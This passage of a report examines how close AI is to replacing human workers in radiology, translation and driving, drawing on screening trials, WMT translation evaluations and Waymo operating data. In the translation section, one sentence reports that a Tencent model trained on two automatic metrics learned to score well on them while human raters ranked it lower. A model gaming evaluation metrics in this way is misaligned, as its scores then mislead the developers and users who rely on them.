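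MASAI tested one program at one reading centre with 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had over five years of experience in breast imaging. Removing the second reader might reduce accuracy more in a less experienced group. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using the method, and ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that staff shortages have been the main reason for adopting it in Sweden and Denmark.

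### PRAIM and the trials still running

PRAIM, a study in the German breast screening programme, was four times the size of MASAI and covered 12 sites, 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compares 260,739 women whose images were read by at least one radiologist using AI support with 201,079 women whose two radiologists both read without it. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, 17.6% higher than the 5.7 in the other group, and the recall rate was slightly lower.

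The adjustment matters a great deal because the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to open the AI viewer, and they used it more often on images that looked harmless. The program classed 59% of the AI group as normal, but only 53% of the control group. Without adjustment, detection was only about 8% higher in the AI group, and recalls were 16% higher rather than slightly lower. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the examinations to balance the two groups on the program's classification and the pair of radiologists reading. This is a reasonable method, but it can correct only for recorded differences.

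PRAIM also included a placebo test, a comparison in which the AI could have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. The researchers took this to mean that no confounding remained. But the 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a bias more than half the size of the main result. PRAIM is good evidence that AI support works across many clinics without obvious harm, but much weaker evidence on the size of the benefit. MASAI, which used random assignment, also found a rise in detection, which makes the direction of the effect believable.

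PRAIM is more informative about the fourth role. The program labelled 57% of all examinations normal, but radiologists read them anyway. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. The gain comes from a second feature, which warns radiologists when they are about to clear an image that the program rates as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

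Skipping the normal images would reduce reading time by less than their share of examinations, because radiologists already read them quickly, in 39 seconds on average compared with 67 for the rest. In the AI group they made up 59% of examinations but about 46% of reading time. The calculation also counts only cancers that radiologists found at screening. A cancer that the program and both readers missed would appear later as an interval cancer and would not be among the 20.

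Two larger randomised trials should add to this evidence. The British government announced EDITH in February 2025 to test whether one specialist using AI can do the work of two, with nearly 700,000 women planned at 30 sites. PRISM, led by the University of California's Los Angeles and Davis campuses, compares American radiologists reading with and without AI help. Neither trial had reported results when MASAI finished. A radiologist makes the final decision on every image in PRISM, so even a very good result would not show whether the program could work alone.

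### Why accurate advice may not help

Seeing an AI system's predictions may not make radiologists more accurate, even if the system is more accurate than most of them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2023, in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without contextual information such as the patient's history. The contextual information made them more accurate, but the AI predictions did not on average.

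The researchers trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treat the two as independent evidence, although both come from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. The program then raises an alarm that is also six times as common in patients with pneumonia. If the alarm were independent of the shadow, the odds would be 36 to 9, or 80%. But if the program is reacting to the same shadow, the alarm adds nothing and the right answer is still 40%. In general, with $s$ for what the radiologist sees and $a$ for the AI's output, the odds should change by

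$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{disease})}{P(a \mid s, \text{no disease})}$$

whereas a radiologist who ignores the overlap leaves out the $s$. The radiologist would have to know how often the program makes the same mistakes as she does, and nobody in a normal clinic tells her that.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from this that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, the best arrangement gives each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help. This supports the fourth role on accuracy grounds, regardless of cost. But the radiologists used the patient's history well, and the AI did not have it, which is a reason not to give every case to the AI.

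In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists with AI did better. This may be because the trial's procedure did not leave them entirely free to decide how much weight to give the program. The program's score determined how many people read an image, and the instruction about the riskiest 1% made recall the default, which counteracts the habit of giving AI too little weight. In PRAIM, where radiologists were free to dismiss the warnings, they dismissed about half. The MASAI results combine the effects of the sorting, the marks and the recall rule, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

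Other experiments have found the opposite error, too much trust. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing wrong AI predictions. In a test with ten readers, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a language model's explanations of its diagnoses helped readers accept correct advice but also led them to accept wrong advice. Expertise offered some protection, but that may not last if people stop practising. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* mentions a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. These results cast doubt on rules that rely on a human in the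 process to catch the machine's mistakes.

Better software may not remove the problem either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). Four programs tested on Norwegian data all have an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93, where AUC is the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen image with cancer above one without. The study suggests that programs working alone may be near the limit of their accuracy, and that the remaining problem is how to combine them with radiologists. Part of that limit probably comes from the mammogram, since some interval cancers are not visible to anyone on the earlier image.

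### Chest X-rays with no radiologist

Normal chest X-rays are the usual candidate for reporting without a human, because they are common and each takes little thought. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, the certification needed to sell a medical device in the European Union, for ChestLink. The program reports normal chest X-rays by itself and refers uncertain cases to a radiologist.

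Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested the program ChestLink on the stored X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal films, while radiologists had described 72% of them as abnormal in their original reports. This comparison favors the program, because radiologists may leave out a minor abnormality that makes no difference to the patient. To miss so few abnormal films, the program had to clear films very cautiously, and it cleared only 28% of the normal ones, or 7.8% of all the films in the study.

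In the imaginary department of 20 radiologists, where reading normal chest X-rays took up the time of 1.2 radiologists, a program that cleared 28% of those X-rays would free about a third of one radiologist's time. The share would be higher for X-rays ordered by family doctors, who refer healthier patients than hospital wards do. Even so, a program accurate enough to license can still clear too few X-rays to save much work.

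### General AI models on hard cases

Transpara and ChestLink each do one narrow task. To replace radiologists in reading scans more broadly, a system would have to interpret any scan, and the main candidates are now general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. The best-known test of these models is Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from Ashoka University in India.

The first version of the test in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with a single diagnosis that an expert could make from the image alone. Qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, the same group tested a newer model. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that the model scored 51% through the ordinary web interface and averaged 57%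 with more computation.

The claim in that title is less certain than it sounds. The first paper also breaks down the trainees' results by type of scan, giving 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-rays. No weighted average of those scores can be as low as 45%, and weighting them by number of cases gives 56%. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3.0 Pro roughly equalled the trainees at best. The jump from 30% to over 50% on 50 cases does not depend on the trainees' score, and it is still a very large improvement for two months.

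RadLE 2.0, which The Decoder reported on in July 2026, has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Measured by the share of correct diagnoses, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, came close to the radiologists. The main score, however, also takes account of confidence. A model that is right with high confidence earns full points, one that is wrong with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" counts as zero. If a confident answer is worth $c$ points and has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

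$$pc - (1-p)c = c(2p - 1)$$

so a confident answer pays only when it is more likely right than wrong. On this scoring the radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. For the question of replacement this is the more relevant result, because a program can report alone only if it recognises the cases it should pass on.

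Radiologists got less than half the available points, so these are unusually hard cases and the scores don't indicate accuracy in everyday work. The format is also artificial, since a radiologist normally has the patient's history, earlier scans and the option of another test, and this could favour either the radiologists or the AI.

Smaller tests suggest where the models fail. *ABRA* (2026) had models operate the software that radiologists use to view scans. When the test supplied the correct findings, most models entered them almost perfectly. When they had to find the abnormalities themselves, the best model succeeded on 25% of the annotation tasks and most of the others on 3% or less. The models did better at assigning mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, where the best score was 64%. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real cases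 chosen because the obvious reading was misleading, and report that the models stop reading an image after the first finding. The sample is small, and one of them works for a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases, but the error is plausible and also common among human readers.

Specialised models that draft whole reports may do better. Harrison.ai says its model was the only one it tested that passed the short-case part of the British radiologists' qualifying exam, according to Axis Imaging News' *Harrison.ai Unveils Radiology AI Model*. The company ran the comparison itself, and it offers the model for research, with a radiologist reviewing each draft. Its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 may have scored badly on one measure because its answers did not follow the usual format of a radiology report, which has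 little to do with whether it detected the disease.

### Do rules or accuracy set the date?

Many people who follow this field think machines already read images well enough, and that regulation, payment and liability keep radiologists in place. Regulation does limit what clinics can do. Germany's binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every screening mammogram independently, so a German clinic could not copy the MASAI method, let alone leave some images unread by any radiologist. In the United States, federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram.

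The way doctors are paid can also discourage automation. Where an insurer pays a doctor a fee for each reading, a clinic that lets a program report alone loses that fee unless the insurer creates a new one for the software. A Swedish region that employs its radiologists on salary frees up their time without losing a fee. This may partly explain why Sweden adopted AI readers early, along with its shortage of radiologists.

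Liability is harder to settle, because automation replaces some errors with others. Going by PRAIM's figures, if a programme screened a million women a year and left the images labelled normal unread, about 100 women a year would have a cancer that radiologists would have found. The software's warnings would lead to nearly 800 diagnoses, though a second reader would have caught some of those anyway. The programme might well find more cancers overall, but each of the 100 women could show that no doctor had looked at her images. It is clear whom to sue when a radiologist signs the report, but without one, the manufacturer or the hospital has to accept responsibility.

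One precedent shows that all three obstacles can be overcome. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, later set a payment for such tests, and the manufacturer accepts liability for the program's results. But the test covers a single yes-or-no question, and many of the patients would otherwise have had no eye examination at all. A hospital that already has a radiologist looking at the scan would gain less from such a program and would find it harder to justify relying on the program alone.

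Whether rules or accuracy determine when AI replaces human readers therefore depends on the role. For the second reader of mammograms, the timing depends largely on rules. The trial evidence is good, and Swedish regions are already replacing that reader with AI, but Germany's guideline forbids it. Other countries with double reading could follow Sweden in the near term if they change their rules.

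The rules are only part of the obstacle to leaving mammograms unread by radiologists. PRAIM's estimate is encouraging, but it was calculated for images that radiologists did read. A regulator could reasonably ask for a randomised trial first. MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the final results, so a similar trial that began in 2027 would report around the end of 2031. National use would then come in the middle term at the earliest, unless regulators accept weaker evidence.

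The claim fits chest X-rays and general diagnosis less well. European certification for autonomous chest reports has existed since 2022, but in the Danish test the program classified films so conservatively that it could handle only 7.8% of them. General models still make too many confident mistakes on difficult scans to work unsupervised, even where the law allows it. But they are improving much faster than the mammography programs, so accuracy could stop being the main obstacle within a few years. Running trials and changing the rules would then take more time.

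## Translation: blind comparisons and experiments with translators

Later biopsies or cancer diagnoses show whether a radiologist was right to clear a mammogram, but translation has no such test. Good translators would each translate the same page differently, and only people can judge how their versions compare with a machine's. Any claim that machines now translate as well as people therefore depends on who the judges were, what they could see, and whose translation they compared with the machine's.

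### How raters grade a translation

In a blind comparison, raters grade translations without knowing which ones a person wrote. For years, many raters could not read the original text and instead scored how well each sentence agreed with a professional's translation, called the reference. Anyone who speaks the target language can do this, so it is cheap, but it tends to give freer translations lower scores. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms earlier findings that crowd workers tend to rank human translations lower when they depart from the reference, and to favour literal machine output.

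Bilingual raters can still miss errors if they see one sentence at a time. For example, a Spanish text might read, "La doctora Ruiz operó a mi padre el lunes. Dice que volverá a andar." The first sentence means "Dr Ruiz operated on my father on Monday", and "doctora" shows that Dr Ruiz is a woman. The second leaves out the subject of "dice", so "He says he will walk again" is a good translation of it by itself. In context, Dr Ruiz is the one speaking, so the translation wrongly attributes her prognosis to the patient. A rater who saw only the second sentence would give this translation full marks.

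Two error-marking schemes are meant to make such judgements more systematic. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, and a formula adds up penalties according to type and severity. With the usual weights, a minor error carries a penalty of one point and a major one five, so the lost prognosis counts as much as five clumsy phrases. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), which is quicker, raters mark minor and major errors, then score the passage from 0 to 100 themselves. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tell raters to give at least 85 to a text that needs minimal proofreading or none, and 65 to 80 to one that needs light proofreading.

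Even so, individual scores vary a lot. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Tencent asked ten annotators to score the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had a standard deviation of almost 16 points on average. A gap of three or four points between two systems is meaningful only when it is averaged over hundreds of passages.

### The 2018 dispute over human parity

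In March 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. Bilingual crowd workers had scored translations by the team's system and by a professional, one sentence at a time, and the scores did not differ significantly. The team defined this as human parity. The definition is generous, because a small or noisy test is more likely to miss a real difference.

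Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed the same translations to professional translators, either as single sentences or as whole documents. On accuracy, the professionals preferred the machine's version of single sentences 50% of the time and the human's 41%, which is not a significant difference. For whole documents, they preferred the human's version by 52% to 37%. On fluency, they preferred the human's version even for single sentences.

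Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) also found, in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, that half of the Chinese test sentences were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On sentences first written in Chinese, raters preferred the human translations to the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than raters without their training.

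Both rebuttals concern the systems of 2018, which translated one sentence at a time and so could not use the rest of the document to identify Dr Ruiz. Current language models can process a whole document. The dispute's lasting effect was on testing. The main annual evaluation now uses texts first written in the source language and shows raters the surrounding document.

### Results from the annual WMT evaluation

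That evaluation takes place at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2025 its organisers chose unusually difficult news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts, and added some fiction and other material. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 16 language pairs, 15 of which had a human reference translation from a translation agency.

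| Language pair | Human reference | Best machine | Place of the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | First |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | First |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | First |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | First |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | −4.4 | First |
| English to Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | −2.5 | Tied for first |
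| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Behind |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Behind |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | Behind |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Behind |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | Behind |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Behind |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Behind |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | Behind |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Behind |

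(Scores are ESA points out of 100, except in the two MQM rows, where they are penalties and closer to zero is better.)

In 2025, at least one machine matched or beat the professional human reference in ten of the 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, was the best machine or tied for best in 14 of the full set of 16. Ten years ago, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024.

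The strength of the evidence from the nine human defeats depends partly on the raters. Kocmi and colleagues describe the raters for six pairs (English to Chinese, Japanese, Estonian, Icelandic and Korean, and Japanese to Chinese) as professional translators or linguists. The human reference came first or tied for first in five of those pairs. In the other nine, the raters were bilingual workers from the platform Toloka or a mixed group of linguists, researchers and students at Charles University in Prague, and the human reference came first only once. If the type of rater made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in 90.

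This looks like the 2018 result, where professionals noticed what others missed. But the comparison wasn't planned, and different sponsors paid for the human translations in different language pairs, so the pairs with professional raters may simply have had better human translations. The raters' speed is also a concern. Those working on English to Ukrainian had two texts to compare but spent 0.3 seconds per word of the original, roughly what an adult needs to read one text silently.

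A researcher with translation experience checked the Serbian results closely and found that the official raters had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. The researcher then regraded 40 documents, this time also giving credit for especially idiomatic passages. The human translation did better than in the official ranking, but Gemini still beat it. This was one person's careful judgement of a small sample.

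Zouhar and colleagues asked professional translators to regrade part of the English to Japanese test, which the human translation had clearly won. They left out the fiction and varied the number of translations shown at once from one to four. The human translation ranked between third and fifth of ten. Its scores ranged from 75.5 to 81.3, compared with 80.4 to 85.4 for Gemini. On their scale, both translations typically need some light proofreading.

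The human reference translations also vary in quality. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined WMT's MQM evaluations from 2022 to 2024 and found errors marked in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. The human reference ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of three in 2024, and they conclude that it is no longer the best translation available. In 2025, however, the human translation came first or tied for first in both MQM pairs. In Japanese to Chinese, which was evaluated in both 2024 and 2025, it rose from second place to first, perhaps because the 2025 texts were harder. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which re-examines 2024 data, finds machines ahead of the reference on accuracy, but its rankings change with the rating method.

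Kocmi and colleagues add that the reference translations may not be revised as much as a published book or a sworn document would be. A machine that beats a reference has therefore matched ordinary agency work. By that standard, the capability date for everyday written text has already passed for pairs such as English to Russian and Czech to German, even allowing for some doubt about the raters.

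Machine translation has not matched human translation in every language. The best machine was ten points behind the human in Icelandic. Machines asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to produce the formal standard language, and those asked for Maasai often produced Swahili. Gemini narrowly beat the human translation into Maasai, but both scored below ten, so the result reflects the limits of the test more than parity. The best systems did worst on speech transcripts, probably because of errors in the automatic transcription. Special tests also showed weaknesses with specialist terms, non-standard spelling and grammatical gender.

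### From human references to machine-made ones

In 2026 the organisers changed their reference translations, which WMT (2026) describes as machine output that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) built software-selected references for ten language pairs that had no human reference of any sort. Human raters scored these references level with the strongest competing systems when the software had kept a leading model's translation, and up to 17 points lower when it had not.

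WMT also entered some human translations as competitors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an AI judge's rankings. Machine drafts corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3 across six language pairs. Translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3 across seven, behind many of the machines. If the judge is right, people can still improve machine drafts but no longer beat them when translating from scratch. But an AI judge may prefer text that stays close to the original's structure, as corrected machine output does. Its developers leave the question open.

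Automatic scores have misled people before. In 2025 Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair, but human raters usually placed it lower. Its developers had used two such metrics as a training signal, so it had learned to score well on them. Kanojia and colleagues found that choosing translations by standard metrics led to a fluent text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, for example Russian instead of Kazakh. Kim and colleagues scored translations against correct references and against copies of those references with the names changed. Even the two best metrics gave translations a higher score against the altered copies about a quarter of the time.

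Language models used as judges agree with human raters more closely than older metrics do. On the 2026 data, *Hy-MT3* reports agreement scores of about 0.83 for the leading AI judges and 0.75 or less for older metrics. The Canadian company Cohere therefore relies on an OpenAI model to grade its own translation system in *North Small Translate* (2026). AI grading is convenient for developers, but a company's claim of human-level translation based on it is weaker evidence than a blind test with professional raters.

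### Translators working with machine drafts

Most professional use of machine translation involves post-editing, in which a translator corrects the machine's draft. The clearest experiment on how better models affect this work is Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024). He gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks and assigned them one of 13 language models or no model. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build them. For each tenfold increase in compute, translators finished 12.3% faster, received grades 0.18 standard deviations higher and earned 16.1% more per minute. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much speed as more skilled ones.

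These gains are steady but do not lead quickly to replacement. If each tenfold increase leaves 87.7% of the previous working time, halving the time takes $n$ increases, where

$$0.877^n = 0.5$$

so $n$ is about 5.3. Merali cites growth in compute of about fourfold a year, at which 5.3 tenfold increases would take almost nine years. Better training methods could shorten this. The calculation also assumes that someone always checks the draft. A client who decides that the draft is good enough to use unread cuts the translator's time to zero in one step, and an experiment in which every participant is a translator cannot show when clients will do that.

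Evidence from ordinary commercial work is more mixed. Terribile (2024), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed 90 million words handled by 879 linguists at a translation company over two and a half years. Post-editing was usually faster than translating from scratch, but not always, and speeds varied so much that averages could mislead. The number of changes a translator made was also a poor guide to the time taken, since a translator may reread a difficult paragraph and check sources without changing anything.

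This matters because many studies count edits instead of measuring time. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators and language-technology experts corrected the same machine translations of specialised texts. The experts' edit rate was more than ten points higher, so the difference came from the editors' habits. A low edit rate may mean that the machine translation was good, or that the editor follows the usual professional advice to leave acceptable wording alone.

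*Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (Mao and Zheng, 2025) surveyed 358 people, mostly translators between English and Chinese. Of these, 84 did not use generative AI, and most of the others said they used it to work faster. The survey did not measure whether it made them faster.

### Literary translation

Machine translations of fiction received the highest scores of any text type at WMT in 2025, and the best system scored 98 or more in several languages. The English source was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, which the organisers had not screened for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that error marking may also give top scores to a translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice.

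Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022), in *Creativity in Translation*, tested for creativity, which error marking leaves out. Professionals translated a short story from English into Catalan and Dutch, either from scratch or by correcting a machine draft. Reviewers found the translations from scratch the most creative, the corrected drafts less so, and the raw machine output least of all. The machine translation system was older and would do worse than today's models, but the result for corrected drafts may still hold with newer systems, because a translator who already has a usable sentence is less likely to look for a better one.

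No general rule requires a human to translate a novel, so publishers, authors and readers decide whether to use one. In late 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning said it would try AI translation, followed by human editing, on some commercial fiction. Publishers of light fiction could stop using human translators in the near term, while a publisher of poetry could keep them indefinitely because poetry readers are partly paying for the translator's choices.

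### Legal and medical translation

In law and medicine, a single wrong word can matter more than the average quality of the page, and the rules reflect this. A 2024 US regulation under the Affordable Care Act lets health providers use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex or technical. US immigration authorities require a translator to certify that a document's translation is complete and accurate, and that the translator is competent to produce it. In Germany, Spain and several other European countries, translations of official documents often need a sworn translator's certificate.

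European Union law gives suspects in criminal cases the right to a translation of essential documents that is good enough to keep the proceedings fair. The law does not ban translation software, but it does require governments to work towards registers of qualified translators.

Most of these rules require a person to take responsibility for the translation but don't specify how to produce it. A sworn translator can check and sign a draft written by a machine. Better software can therefore reduce the human work on each document, but the deployment date can't be reached until the rule changes.

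Hospitals have medical reasons to keep the check, especially in smaller languages. Brewster and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on instructions for parents taking a child home from hospital. The machines did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but worse in Haitian Creole. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but a hospital would need a new test in each language before it stopped checking. Families who speak the least-tested languages also often have the most trouble finding a human translator.

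### Live interpreting

An interpreter has to start speaking before she knows how the sentence ends. German often puts the main verb last, so someone interpreting it into English must either wait and fall behind, or guess and perhaps correct herself aloud. Machines face the same choice and must also recognise the speech correctly. WMT's speech test was the hardest for machines in 2025, but it let them work from a finished recording with no time limit, so it probably understates how hard live interpreting is.

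Fantinuoli and Prandi (2021) compared a machine with professional interpreters on live speeches. The interpreters were easier to understand, while the machine conveyed slightly more of the content. A likely reason is that interpreters summarise when a speaker goes too fast, and a machine doesn't have to. A summary may be fine for a conference listener, but in an asylum interview a hesitation or an omitted date can affect whether an official believes the applicant.

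American federal courts must use certified or otherwise qualified interpreters in cases the government brings. The 2024 health regulation requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. Tourists and colleagues in informal meetings face no such rules and can already use software, often where nobody would have hired an interpreter. Courts and hospitals could plausibly do without human interpreters in the middle term at the earliest, because governments would have to change the rules and would want trials in many languages first. Having a person check the machine's output works for documents but does not help much with speech, because anyone listening closely enough to catch errors as they happen is already doing most of an interpreter's job.

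## Driverless cars and trucks: operating and crash records

As with live interpreting, a driver who has to watch the road and be ready to take the wheel is still doing most of the job. Cars that need such a driver have been on sale for years and have not replaced drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs cars with no driver. By late 2026, several thousand of them were carrying paying passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas.

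### Automation levels, operating areas and remote assistance

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the human may look away in certain conditions but has to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human backup because it can stop safely by itself if it can't continue. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could, but nobody has built one. The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not how good the driving is, so a Level 2 car may cope with more kinds of road than a Level 4 car.

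A Level 4 car drives itself only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather conditions that its developer has approved. Waymo's approved area in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles in October 2026, according to the company. The company can widen the domain as its software improves, or narrow it overnight when something goes wrong.

When a Waymo car encounters a situation its software may not handle, such as a removal van blocking the lane, it can send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path, while the car still steers and brakes itself. In February 2026 Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, reported one for every 15 to 20 cars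 in 2023.

Operators' reports to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, allow a rough check of how often driverless cars need remote help. Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides or one every 206 miles, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. City figures in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) put Waymo's California fleet at 2,100 cars or more, so a typical car needed help slightly less than once a day. If each stop took ten minutes to handle, an average of 12 people on duty at any time could handle them all.

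The average doesn't show how hard it is to help many cars at once, a problem human drivers don't pose because they don't rely on shared support staff. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* Waymo explained afterwards that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm, and that so many asked at once that a backlog built up.

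### How fast Waymo has grown

Waymo announces its weekly paid rides from time to time, usually as round numbers. The May 2024 figure below comes from Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*; the August 2024 figure from Mathews (2024), *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*; the April 2025 and March 2026 figures from Levin, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*; and the other two from the investment research firm Sacra.

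| Date | Paid rides per week | Average monthly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 26% |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | 8% |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 4% |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 | not disclosed |

A tenfold rise in 22 months is very fast, but the growth rate fell at every step. In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company would pass one million paid weekly rides by the end of the year, Claims Journal reported. Waymo has since expanded from ten metropolitan areas to 15, but the highest figure it has announced is still "over half a million". An automated forecast from the website FutureSearch puts the next announced figure at about 650,000, with only a 10% chance of it exceeding 880,000. The forecast is based partly on Waymo's fleet, which had reached 4,488 vehicles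 in November, and on its driverless miles, which rose from 3.9 million a week in the second quarter to 6 million.

Waymo's mileage in California is a poor guide to how many rides it provides. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its miles in the state rose 18% to 33.3 million, while its rides fell 3% to 4.08 million. Its cars drove 47.9% of those miles with no passenger, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including a fleet that grew faster than demand, cars preparing to serve new areas, and disruption from a pause in freeway service. Human ride-hailing drivers also cover many miles without passengers. California's air regulator put their share at 38.5% for 2018, about nine percentage points below Waymo's.

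September was nevertheless a record month, with 1.53 million rides in California, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than the weekly peak in April.

Waymo's national ride total has to be estimated. Herger estimates about four million rides a month by scaling up a San Francisco Bay Area figure of 1.4 million by fleet size. But that figure can hardly be for the Bay Area alone, because all of California averaged only about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, or 1.25 million a month. California has roughly 55% of Waymo's cars. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the national figure for September would be about 650,000 rides a week. It was probably lower, because many of the other cities are new.

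Waymo provides about 1% of American ride-hailing trips, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate that driverless cars had 0.3% of the market at the end of 2024. Waymo was then giving somewhat under 200,000 rides a week, which implies a total market of 50 to 65 million rides a week. Ride-hailing is a small part of driving. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's 6 million miles a week are about one ten-thousandth of that.

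### Other robotaxis, and trucks

Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its separate robotaxi service still operated only in Austin in March 2026, and only a few of the cars there ran without a human safety monitor, according to Levin. Tesla later launched the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, also in Austin. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, opened an investigation one day after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Amazon's Zoox carries passengers with nobody else aboard, in a pod that also has no steering wheel, but in March it served only pilot areas in Las Vegas and San Francisco.

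The Chinese company Baidu comes closest to Waymo's scale. It said its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 rides a week by the end of October 2025, all with no driver in the car. Pony.ai runs driverless taxis in several large Chinese cities, and WeRide also runs them in Abu Dhabi. These companies do not publish crash records as detailed as the American ones, so their rides are evidence of deployment but provide little evidence about safety.

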